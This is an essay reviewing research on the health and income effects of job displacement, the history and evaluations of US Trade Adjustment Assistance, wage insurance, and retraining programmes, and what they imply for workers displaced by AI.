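Loss of status or prospects is harder to measure. After the car plants closed, opioid deaths rose most among white men aged 18 to 34, by 20.1 per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among older white men. Many of the younger men were too young to have had long careers at the plants, so their deaths fit a loss of local prospects better than a loss of their own pay. But most of the increase among younger white adults came from illicit opioids, so differences in drug use may also explain the larger rise among younger men. Venkataramani and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

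### Whether safety nets reduce the harm

If income and insurance explain much of the harm, countries with generous benefits and public health care should see fewer deaths after layoffs. The Nordic results, which Sullivan and von Wachter summarise, are mixed:

- In Sweden, men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988 had higher death rates for up to four years.
- In Norway, people who lost their jobs when plants cut staff between 1993 and 1998 were somewhat more likely to die between 1999 and 2002.
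- In Finland, a study of workplace closures and cuts found no such increase in deaths.
- In Denmark, researchers found no effect on stress-related illness.

Strong safety nets therefore do not reliably prevent the early rise in deaths. They may still reduce long-run harm, because displaced workers typically lose less pay in Europe than in the United States. The Nordic studies followed people too briefly to show whether safety nets do this.

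Comparisons between American states are more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots raised deaths among middle-aged men by less in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The difference was clearest for suicides and overdoses. Generous states also differ from others in ways that affect health, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. Still, it is the most direct evidence that support for displaced workers could save lives.

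### Why deaths fall in recessions

Christopher Ruhm showed in *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) that American states' death rates fall when their economies weaken. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found the same for the Great Recession, which began in 2007. They estimated that a rise in unemployment as large as that recession's lowered the annual death rate by about 2.3% for at least ten years. About three quarters of the avoided deaths were among elderly people. Cleaner air was an important reason for the overall decline.

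These findings are compatible with higher death rates among displaced workers, because displaced workers are a small share of the population. Suppose a state of one million people has 9,000 deaths in a normal year. A recession displaces 10,000 long-tenure workers, of whom 40 would normally die in a year. If their risk doubles, 40 more of them die. If everyone else's death rate falls by 2%, about 180 fewer people die, so total deaths in the state fall by about 140.

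Sullivan and von Wachter add that the average worker loses little lifetime income in a recession and gains some free time. The displaced men lost far more income and gained little free time, because most were soon working again. Much of the harm also came years later, after the recession had ended. Overdoses may be an exception to the general fall in deaths. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, which covers research on the overdose epidemic, links higher unemployment to more overdose deaths, although Venkataramani and colleagues describe the evidence on unemployment as mixed.

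The comparison with recessions may be too favourable to AI. Recessions save lives partly because people produce and travel less, and pollution falls. If AI displaces workers while the economy grows, they could still die sooner, but the rest of the population would not get those benefits. The extra deaths would also be hard to detect in national statistics. In the example, 40 extra deaths would raise the state's total by only 0.4%, so a government would have to track displaced workers to notice the increase.

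## Trade Adjustment Assistance: help promised in advance that reached few

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to trade, decades before Chinese imports surged in the 2000s. It is therefore the best American test of whether a government can prepare such help in advance. The programme failed most displaced workers, but those it did help seem to have gained more than early evaluations suggested. Wage insurance, a small part of the programme, may have cost the government nothing.

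### A law that helped nobody for seven years

In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade. He was serving on a commission that President Eisenhower had appointed to review foreign economic policy, and it rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. According to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), John F. Kennedy, then a new senator, soon introduced a similar bill, and as a presidential candidate he used the idea to win union support for lower tariffs. As president he argued that workers hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

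The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 promised workers generous help. Its weekly allowances, combined with unemployment insurance, could replace up to 75% of a worker's former wage for a year, and workers in training could receive the allowances for another 26 weeks. Training was free, and workers could also apply for help with moving costs.

To qualify, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Workers at a shoe factory that closed in 1965 could have proved that imported shoes had taken its customers and still failed, because imports had risen for reasons unrelated to any tariff cut, or because the factory's old machinery had contributed more to the closure. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, and the Tariff Commission, which judged the claims, interpreted it even more strictly. The Kennedy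 and Johnson administrations seem to have neglected the problem. In the program's first six-plus years, the commission received 26 petitions and approved none. It approved the first in November 1969.

Trade Adjustment Assistance existed for seven years before anyone could use it. Congress had already passed the law, but workers could not provide the proof it required. People who argue for preparing early usually worry instead that legislation will take too long.

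### Expansions, cuts and the 2022 lapse

In 1973 President Nixon proposed to phase out TAA and pay more generous unemployment benefits to everyone who lost a job. Congress instead expanded TAA in the Trade Act of 1974, which also made it easier for presidents to get trade agreements through Congress. The act raised TAA benefits, loosened the eligibility test and required a decision on each petition within 60 days. The government approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, including nearly 700,000 in 1980.

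That growth made the programme a target for cuts. In 1981 Congress reduced the allowances at President Reagan's request. Officials approved 81% of claims in 1980 but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982, just when western Pennsylvania's steelworkers were losing their jobs. Far fewer people applied, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme had been abolished.

Later expansions again came with trade deals. In 1993, alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Congress extended help to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002, when President George W. Bush wanted authority to negotiate new agreements, Democrats secured a tax credit for health insurance and coverage for workers who made parts for products that competed with imports. The largest expansion since the 1970s came in 2009, in the stimulus law passed during the Great Recession. It covered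 service workers for the first time and paid people in training allowances for up to two and a half years. The government approved about 280,000 workers in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980.

Congress extended the programme in 2015, again with a trade bill. After that, trade agreements lost support in both parties, and nobody needed TAA to help pass one. It lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it, and by March 2026 it was serving only workers approved before the lapse. The Trump administration has proposed ending it completely.

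Tying aid to trade deals also damaged the programme between deals. In the 1980s states had to apply for new administrative money every year, so they could not hire permanent staff to advise workers. The 1974 law had created a trust fund meant to grow as imports grew, but no government ever put it into operation. Unions came to call TAA "burial insurance" because it paid workers after their jobs were gone, and they put more effort into stopping imports. Business groups and conservatives thought it wasteful. The programme therefore had few committed defenders even while it was growing.

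### From layoff to help

Workers couldn't simply apply for TAA, because someone first had to persuade the Department of Labor that trade had cost the whole plant its jobs. Suppose a furniture factory closed and laid off 300 people. The workers, or a union on their behalf, would file a petition, and the department would assign it to an investigator. By the programme's later years, the investigator was looking for any one of three links to trade:

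- Imports had reduced the factory's sales.
- The owner had moved production abroad.
- The factory supplied, or bought from, a business that had been hurt in one of the first two ways.

Investigators could use subpoenas to obtain company records, but they had to judge whether trade or something else, such as new machinery, had caused the layoffs. The department has approved 60.6% of petitions since the programme began. An approval covered everyone who lost a job at the plant during a set period. Each worker then had to enrol, and had to take part in training to keep the extended unemployment benefits.

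The 60-day limit of 1974 applied only to the decision on a petition. It did not cover the time before someone filed, or the time workers needed after an approval to hear about it, enrol and choose a course. Even those who got help often waited months or years after their layoff. Among the Pennsylvania men who lost long-held jobs, the risk of dying was highest in the following year, so help this slow would have missed the worst period. An official evaluation also described workers who had spent decades in one factory and were in "emotional turmoil" when they had to choose a new career.

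Help could move faster when the employer and the union organised it themselves, because nobody had to prove to a federal investigator what had caused a layoff. In the 1960s some unions negotiated "automation funds" for workers displaced by machines. Managers, union officials and outside experts made the decisions. At the meatpacker Armour & Company, the fund's leaders struggled at first, then adjusted their mix of retraining and help with moving as they learned what worked. The funds did not undo the damage of the layoffs.

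Communities got even less help than workers. Congress set up a programme in 1993 to give loans and grants to counties that lost jobs because of NAFTA. It took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. A broader programme for communities began in 2009, but Congress had repealed it by 2012.

### How many workers it reached

Equitable Growth compares the roughly 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports with the roughly 130,000 workers a year whom TAA covered from 2004 to 2006. This makes coverage look worse than it was, because the first number is a total for many years and the second is annual. The losses averaged at most about 200,000 a year over the 12 years of the estimate, so TAA's annual coverage was equal to roughly two thirds of that number or more. Economists who think the China shock was smaller would put the proportion higher.

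Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered workers hurt by trade with any country, not only China, and being covered meant only that the government had approved a petition. Fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training, equal to about a quarter of the yearly job loss. TAA also could not help the many young people who never got a factory job, because they had no layoff to petition about.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that Trade Adjustment Assistance spent $441 million on 21,286 people in 2021, or about $20,700 each. At least 2 million Americans a year were losing jobs for all causes, so the programme reached about 1% of them. Spending per person was substantial, but the total was small because so few people got in.

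### Two evaluations that disagree

For decades nearly every evaluation of TAA was discouraging. The best known, which the policy research firm Mathematica completed for the Department of Labor in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed workers who did not take part. Participants fell behind while they trained. After four years they had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much pay by then that their total income was lower, even counting the programme's payments. Mathematica estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, including the cost of services but not any benefit from making free-trade legislation easier to pass.

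In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman found large gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance. He used differences between investigators, some of whom approved many more petitions than others, even from the same industry. Which investigator a plant got had little to do with its workers' prospects, so he could treat the assignment as nearly random.

Suppose two groups of 100 similar workers file petitions. A lenient investigator handles the first group, and 60 of its workers enter the programme. A strict one handles the second, and only 30 do. If the first group goes on to earn $15,000 more per person over ten years, the only likely reason is that 30 more of its workers took part. Dividing $15,000 by 0.3, the difference in participation rates, gives a gain of $50,000 for each extra participant.

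Hyman found that workers who retrained through TAA gained about $50,000 in earnings, even though they gave up about $10,000 in income during the training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The gains faded over time, but only in states where training was short.

| | Mathematica (2012) | Hyman (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | Participants and similar unemployed people outside the programme | Workers whose petitions went to lenient or strict investigators |
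| Follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Effect on workers | Lower total income | About $50,000 more in earnings |
| Effect on society | Loss of $53,802 per participant | Net gain |

The disagreement most likely comes from Mathematica's comparison group. A displaced machinist who expects a long job search has more reason to join a programme that requires training than one who expects to find work next month. The two can look identical in age, schooling and former pay, but the one who joins will probably earn less afterwards whether or not the training works. Mathematica acknowledged that its groups may have differed in ways it could not observe. Hyman's method is stronger here because it relies on differences in investigators' leniency, which are unrelated to workers' private expectations.

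Mathematica's shorter follow-up does not by itself explain why it found a loss and Hyman found a gain. If training takes two years, costs a worker $10,000 in lost pay and leaves the worker $50,000 ahead after ten years, the worker has to gain $60,000 in the last eight. Spread evenly, that is $7,500 a year, which would put the worker $5,000 ahead by the end of year four. Hyman found that the gains were largest early on, so the lead at that point would be bigger.

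Timing probably mattered, because many of Mathematica's participants finished training during the Great Recession, when few employers were hiring, while Hyman used 20 years of records. Hyman's result applies only to borderline petitions, which a strict investigator would deny and a lenient one would approve. If a plant has plainly moved to Mexico, both would approve the petition, so comparing their decisions can't show how the program affected that plant's workers.

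A 2011 study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no statistical evidence that TAA improved employment overall, but participants who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not. More determined people may choose to train, which would exaggerate the difference. Hyman's study is still the better guide to the training's effects because its design, unlike Mathematica's, deals with that problem. Whether TAA justified its whole cost is less certain.

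### Votes and demands for tariffs

Kennedy's bargain also had a political purpose, because workers who could count on help would have less reason to oppose trade. Three studies reviewed by Equitable Growth suggest that this worked where the government approved the help.

Yotam Margalit studied the 2004 presidential election, using TAA applications to identify where trade had eliminated jobs. Voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, and the effect was larger where the government had refused a larger share of the workers who applied. Margalit checked whether officials had refused more petitions in Democratic-leaning counties and found that they had not.

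Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc studied 25 years of requests for tariff protection and found that counties with a record of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests. Refused petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump won a slightly smaller share of the 2016 vote in counties where the government had approved more TAA petitions, in both the Republican primaries and the general election.

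All three studies compare places, and places with many approvals may differ in other ways. For example, unions filed many of the petitions, and unions also influence how people vote. The effects on the 2016 vote were modest. But if refusals do provoke a backlash, a strict test causes political harm as well as hardship for the workers it excludes, and a government would have to weigh that against the money it saves.

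### How wage insurance works

Retraining makes more sense for a 35-year-old than for a 58-year-old, who has fewer years left to earn back the lost pay. In 2002 Congress started a pilot that gave older workers an alternative, and a permanent version followed in 2009. The permanent program was open to workers from approved plants who were at least 50 and had taken a lower-paid job. It paid them half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Anyone earning more than $50,000 in the new job was ineligible. Both limits were slightly higher at first.

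The table shows the payments for a worker who used to earn $50,000 and starts a new job soon after the layoff.

| New pay | Half the yearly gap | Paid over two years | Share of the two-year loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 50% |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 (limit) | 25% |

The two-year eligibility period began when the worker found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. In most states those benefits lasted 26 weeks, and waiting longer than that for a better offer reduced what a worker could collect. Someone who took a $40,000 job a year after the layoff had used up six months of eligibility and could collect only $7,500.

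In theory, this pushes people back to work. While the payments last, a $30,000 offer is worth $40,000 a year, so people look harder for work and accept offers they would have refused. But they may settle for a poor job and be stuck with low pay when the payments end.

The income limit would exclude many of the office workers whom AI might displace. An accountant whose salary falls from $90,000 to $60,000 would receive nothing under these rules. Any version for workers displaced by AI would need higher limits, which would cost more.

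Private insurers don't offer this kind of cover. Hyman and colleagues suggest this is partly because workers know more about their own risk than an insurer does, so only those who expect to lose their jobs would buy the policy. The problem could be worse with AI, because an employee may see the software arriving long before an insurer does.

### What happened at age 50

Because eligibility began at 50, Hyman and colleagues could compare workers just above and just below that age who had lost their jobs in the same kinds of layoffs. They linked TAA petitions to census records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Workers aged 49 and 51 should otherwise have similar prospects, except that federal disability benefits are easier to get from age 50 and draw some people out of work.

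To remove that effect, the economists made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had refused and who therefore could not get wage insurance at any age. Suppose the employment rate at approved plants is 7 percentage points higher for workers just over 50 than for those just under 50, but 3 points lower at refused plants. The estimated effect of wage insurance is then the difference, 10 points.

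Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the two years after their layoff. Equitable Growth reports the paper's percentage-point figures as "8 percent to 17 percent", which would be a much smaller effect. If half of the ineligible workers had jobs, an increase of 8 to 17 percentage points would mean that 58 to 67% of eligible workers did, while an increase of 8 to 17 percent would mean that at most 58.5% did.

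The employment gain disappeared after four years. By then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the wage insurance payments, than those just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. Eligible workers had also spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work. At $11,000 a quarter, that extra work would bring in about $14,000, so most of the earnings gain came from going back to work sooner. The payments did not lead people into growing industries, as supporters had hoped, or into better firms, but the economists found no sign that eligible workers had accepted lower wages.

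The payments saved the government money on net, because extra taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits outweighed them. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The average recipient collected about $5,600, and in one state's records about 30% of eligible workers claimed, which comes to around $1,700 per eligible worker. Tax at only 10% on the extra $18,000 would cover that.

That state was Virginia, where Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, had earlier compared workers who lost their jobs at ages 50 to 54 with those who lost them at 45 to 49. The older group went back to work sooner, as in the national study. After three years, though, they were no more likely to be employed than the younger group, and their earnings relative to former pay were slightly lower. This comparison is cruder than the national study, with 2,030 workers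 in five-year age bands, but it is a reason not to expect lasting gains.

Nearly all of the younger workers in Virginia used TAA's training or income support, so the study compares two kinds of support. If Hyman is right that the training raised long-run earnings, then wage insurance did about as well as the training. In the national study, the economists used a model of job search with different benefit levels to test whether their result depended on TAA's extended benefits, and concluded that it did not.

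### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered a higher rate than the American scheme but did less well, with only modest effects. It offered a random sample of workers in five cities 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for two years. The sample was small, and few people collected anything, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In a follow-up survey, workers mostly said they could not find a suitable one in time.

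Germany paid workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job half the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second. Researchers told some eligible people about the scheme and compared them with others who had not been told. Those who were told were more likely to know about the scheme but hardly more likely to claim, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether the scheme raised employment.

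These results reflect the application rules more than wage insurance itself, since so few people received the money. The American pilot of 2002 had the same 26-week deadline as the Canadian project and was little used. Claims rose markedly after the 2009 law relaxed the conditions. A related Canadian programme gave people a year to find full-time work and paid them half the gap between their earnings and a fixed target. It raised employment and earnings by about as much as the American scheme and also paid for itself.

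The larger unknown is how wage insurance would work at scale. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for it, and employers did not know which applicants were eligible. If millions of people had it, some would take jobs that others would otherwise have got, and employers might offer lower pay, knowing that the government would cover half of a worker's lost wages. Hyman and colleagues warn that their finding of no net cost assumes a small programme. The finding also comes from people around 50, so it doesn't show how a 30-year-old would respond.

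### What a national scheme might cost

The economist Robert Litan has argued for insurance of this kind for 40 years, first with Robert Lawrence in 1986 and then with Lori Kletzer in 2001. In 2026, Brookings published his costed plan to protect workers from disruption that AI might cause, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, recommends designing and testing wage insurance now because AI's effects on jobs are so uncertain.

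The official displacement survey allows a rough estimate of the cost of wage insurance alone. If all of the 2.5 million or so Americans displaced each year fared like the long-tenured workers in the survey, about a third, or 840,000, would end up in a new job that paid less. At the TAA average of $5,600 each, payments would total about $4.7 billion a year, before any savings on unemployment benefits.

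If AI raised total displacement to four times its present rate, wage insurance would cost about $19 billion. Higher limits for office workers could double or triple that. Even then, it would be a small fraction of the $1.5 trillion a year that Sperling's 20 million public jobs would cost. But the comparison is fair only if displaced workers can find new jobs, because wage insurance pays nothing to those who cannot.

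### Whether the cause of job loss should matter

TAA based eligibility on the cause of a worker's job loss, and several proposals would do the same for AI. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu outlines "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, she would put more weight on a guaranteed income. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* also argues for a separate scheme, because displaced workers cannot wait for their industry to recover if AI has made it obsolete.

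There are good reasons to single out these workers. Someone whose skills no employer wants any longer has a harder time finding work than someone who lost a job because the employer was badly run. Workers displaced by trade seem to have suffered more than others who lost their jobs, partly because so many of the losses were in the same places. A targeted scheme also costs less, and a government could finance it with a tax on the firms that gain from AI.

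It is harder to prove that AI caused a job loss than that trade did, because AI leaves less evidence. TAA's investigators could look for imported goods, falling sales or a factory that had moved abroad, and they still differed widely in how many petitions they approved. Suppose an insurance company with 200 claims handlers buys AI software in the same year that it loses a large client and its borrowing costs rise, and then cuts 40 jobs. The managers themselves may not know how many of the 40 they would have kept without the software. If the company were taxed for jobs lost to AI, they would have a reason to blame the loss of the client. It would be even harder to trace job losses to AI at a rival that never bought the software but lost business to a company that did.

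Hyman and colleagues found that refused workers also had similar observable characteristics to approved ones, and most of the plants that petitioned belonged to firms making mass layoffs. Employment fell further at firms with approved petitions, so the investigators were detecting a real difference, but many of the workers they refused had lost their jobs in much the same circumstances.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* instead argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours repairing unemployment insurance over inventing something new. Nixon's 1973 proposal rested on the same idea, as does Sperling's plan for wage insurance and training. Equitable Growth would build a strong general system and add extra help for people with unusual losses. It says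 it would be odd to give a well-paid professional displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

Equitable Growth also suggests naming high-risk occupations in advance and making anyone who loses a job in one of them eligible for any targeted aid. That would remove the investigation and most of the delay, but existing measures of AI exposure disagree about which occupations are high-risk.

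Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute in 2026, object to both approaches. They argue that earlier efforts to ease such transitions did little for workers and raised costs for society, and that similar efforts now could leave millions idle. Mathematica's results on TAA's training support their argument, while Hyman's contradict it. The worry about idleness applies best to long benefits that people lose when they start work, and poorly to wage insurance, which people receive only if they have a job and which brought workers back sooner.

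Wage insurance also does not require officials to establish why a worker lost a job. They need only the old wage and the new one, and larger losses bring larger payments, up to the limit. The American scheme covered only workers displaced by trade because it was part of TAA, but a national version could drop the petition. It would still leave out graduates whom no firm has hired, because they have no former wage to insure.

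## Retraining after job loss: what the trials found

Wage insurance pays people who have already found another job, so most plans for AI also include retraining to help people who are still looking. Researchers have tested American training programmes in dozens of randomised trials, with very uneven results. Ordinary public training raises pay a little at best. A few programmes that prepare people for occupations where employers are hiring have raised pay by thousands of dollars a year, but they are small and mostly take people on low incomes.

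### The national trial of public training

The federal government pays for much of its job training through local job centres. Under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, these centres offered three levels of help. Anyone could use core services, such as tools for finding and applying for jobs. Intensive services added help from a staff member, such as a skills assessment or career advice. Some people could then get funding for a training course, usually as a voucher.

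Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a trial of these services in 28 randomly chosen areas. More than 35,000 people joined between November 2011 and April 2013, and the researchers randomly assigned each person the levels of help they could use for the next 15 months. The table shows participants' outcomes over 30 months, based on surveys.

| Help available | Took any training | Extra earnings compared with core services only |
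|---|---|---|
| Core services only | 34% | – |
| Core services and staff help | 41% | $7,100 |
| Core services, staff help and funded training | 50% | $3,400 (not statistically significant) |

Staff help raised earnings by 20% in the surveys. In employers' records the gain was $3,300 over three years, or 7%, which was still more than the help cost. Even the smaller gain is surprising, because people offered the help received on average only 27 more minutes of individual attention than people limited to core services. Advisers may have steered them towards better courses. People offered the help were more likely to earn a qualification, although they had to pay for their training themselves or find other grants.

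The trial detected no benefit from access to training money, and Mathematica calls this part of the evidence inconclusive. After 15 months, only 31% of the people who could get the funding had used it, while many people in the other groups had trained without it. The trial therefore compared a group in which 50% trained with one in which 41% did, and it could easily have missed the effect of that 9-point gap on pay. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $6,000 a year, average pay in the group with funding would be only $540 higher (0.09 × $6,000), or about 4% of the roughly $14,000 a year that people limited to core services earned.

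Still, none of the results suggest a large gain. Only 41% of the people with access to funding who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees left before finishing. The timing was also bad, with unemployment at about 8% in 2012 and training budgets at their lowest for more than a decade. About 77% of the participants had no education beyond high school, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years, so they were very different from the office workers AI might displace.

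A wider review, Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, also found small effects. The independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomised American studies. On average, a training place cost about $13,000, and being offered one made a person two to three percentage points more likely to have a job and raised their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

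Gains of this size would barely affect national unemployment. Training a million displaced workers would cost the government $13 billion, and 20,000 to 30,000 more people would have jobs. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would lower the unemployment rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

### Programmes that train for specific occupations

In sectoral training, providers work with employers who are hiring to design short courses for specific occupations. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed the randomised evidence and found earnings gains of 12 to 34% after training. Their review covers four evaluations of nine programmes, according to J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* (2022). One of them, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four providers in Tulsa, New York City and northeast Ohio. Schaberg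 and Greenberg (2019), in *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*, reported that its gains could last beyond two years and in some cases grew after that.

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) linked participants in 37 trials to their federal tax records, which allow a longer follow-up. The table shows the average yearly gain in three of the trials over the second to fifth years after enrolment, in 2025 dollars.

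| Programme | Participants | What it provided | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up United, 2013–14 | Disadvantaged young adults | Five months of classes and a six-month internship | $9,627 |
| Per Scholas, New York, 2005 | Unemployed and underemployed adults | A 15-week course in information technology (IT) | $8,747 |
| Paid Work Experience, Los Angeles, 2013 | Welfare recipients | A subsidised job | $2,004 |

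The Per Scholas trial was small, so the true earnings gain could be anywhere from about $3,900 to $13,600. But the people who took the course were still earning more than the control group a decade later.

Chetty and colleagues used machine learning to study programmes and years that no trial covered. They used the tax records of people with similar work histories who never enrolled to predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme. Checked against the 37 trials, the method had a typical bias of about $1,700 a year, which is small compared with the gains from the best programmes. By this method, programmes that produced large gains after two years were still producing them 10 to 15 years after enrolment.

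These results are not all independent, because Katz is an author of both studies. Chetty also leads an organisation that invests in training programmes. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's guide to research, judges the evidence more harshly, crediting Year Up and Project QUEST, a similar programme in Texas, with only one or two positive effects each. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that some of the clearinghouse's rules are arbitrary in this context and that it left out newer, more favourable reports. The tax records support the favourable reading of Year Up's effect on earnings. They follow nearly every participant for years and do not depend on who answers a survey.

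### Why sectoral training raises pay

Providers screen applicants and admit those they expect to finish the course and do well in the job. The trials assigned people at random after this screening, so it does not by itself explain the gains. But the results apply only to people who can pass it, and a government that opened the same courses to every displaced worker should expect smaller gains.

Katz and colleagues found that WorkAdvance raised earnings mainly by moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, and less by getting more of them into work. They think it was important that the training opened well-paid fields to people whom employers there would not usually consider, and that it taught skills a certificate could prove to any employer. Firms tend to provide too little training in such widely recognised skills. If a company spends $10,000 training a technician for a recognised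 certificate, a competitor that spent nothing can hire the technician away by offering $2,000 more. A training provider outside the firm does not lose its investment when the technician changes employers.

Placement into jobs also seems to matter. Year Up had larger effects in the places and years where it placed more trainees in jobs in the field they had trained for. A strong local job market could explain both the placements and the larger effects, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. But it fits the disappointing results of ordinary public training, in which most people who trained for an occupation never worked in it. The benefit also outlasts the first job. About 90% of Year Up participants changed jobs within five years, and Chetty and colleagues estimate that those who did still earned $5,762 a year more than they would have without the programme.

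### Applying the results to people displaced by AI

The best programmes train very few people. Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST gave Chetty and colleagues records of about 84,000 people who trained outside the trials between 2007 and 2023. That is roughly 5,000 a year, or about 0.2% of the 2.5 million or so Americans displaced each year.

Sectoral programmes are difficult to expand. According to Anthropic's review, attempts to replicate them have often failed. One of the review's explanations, reported by the trade publication Work Shift, is that a provider can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand. Results also vary within a single programme. Year Up's estimated yearly earnings gain rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, but in some cities the gains were much smaller and did not grow. Governments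 can expand another kind of employer-linked training quickly. In France, subsidies more than doubled the number of apprentices to a million in five years, though some of that money may have paid for training that firms would have provided anyway.

Most of the evidence comes from people who had little income to lose by retraining. Participants in the Per Scholas trial had earned $13,806 on average in the year before it. An accountant displaced from a $90,000 job might be able to earn $50,000 elsewhere. A course that raised earnings as much as Year Up did would bring that to about $60,000, still a third below the old salary. Two years of full-time study might lead to a better job, but the accountant would give up $100,000 in pay. Someone with ten working years left after the course would need to earn an extra $10,000 a year to recover that. The Anthropic review warns that sectoral programmes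 are not designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to get back to their old incomes.

A further problem is that Per Scholas trained people for IT jobs and other programmes in the tax study trained them for customer service, two fields now among the most exposed to AI. The gains have held up so far. People who joined Year Up in 2022 gained an estimated $9,077 a year, less than the 2017 group but almost as much as in the trial. The estimates start in the second year after enrolment, so this one covers 2024 and 2025, when many offices were already using AI.

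### How well AI-exposed workers retrain

Benjamin Hyman, who found large gains from TAA's training, has also studied workers exposed to AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023. The programmes in Mathematica's trial, and their successors under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), paid for the training. Most of the records lacked occupation codes, which left about 108,000 that the economists could match to a similar person who had received only job-search help. The matched pairs had the same broad occupation and similar AI exposure, left the programme in the same year, and were as close as possible in age, sex, education and location.

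In the nine months after the programme, trainees from occupations with above-median AI exposure earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, a gain about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees aiming for AI-intensive jobs gained about $1,040, 29% less than the average for exposed workers. In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had grown from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to more courses that teach people to work with AI.

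These estimates and Mathematica's trial, which found no gain from access to training money, can both be right. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is about $5,900 a year, and the trial could easily have missed a gain of $6,000. The matched comparison may also overstate the gain, because caseworkers decide who gets training and may choose the more determined applicants. Chetty and colleagues found that older methods using short work histories were typically biased by $4,000 to $4,500 a year, which is most of the gain that Hyman and colleagues report. Hyman and colleagues' comparison is better than those methods in one respect, because everyone in it had gone to a job centre for help and the two groups had similar earnings before the programme. I am more cautious about the main sample, which includes only people who had earnings in all six quarters, although the economists say that relaxing this rule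 changes little.

Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results do not mean everyone should take a training course, because the programme mostly serves lower-income displaced workers. The exposed workers in the sample were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks.

A larger set of WIOA records gives less hopeful results. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million periods of participation, without a control group, and found that 45% of people returned to their old industry and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 5% of them had received any training, however, so these figures mostly describe people who got help with a job search. Apprenticeships had the best results, but they made up just 2% of training in 2023–24.

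Job-search help may be enough for many people. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, published by Brookings, estimated that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed jobs have a good capacity to change jobs. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and low capacity, and most of them do clerical or administrative work. The researchers scored each occupation on its workers' savings, age, skills and local opportunities, according to Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026).

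The score is assigned by occupation, so a 60-year-old programmer with no savings counts as adaptable. It also measures advantages that should help people find work, not how many would find it. The total depends on the data used. The underlying paper, Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), gives 6.1 million in a version that covers 356 occupations and 3.3 million in a version that covers 300.

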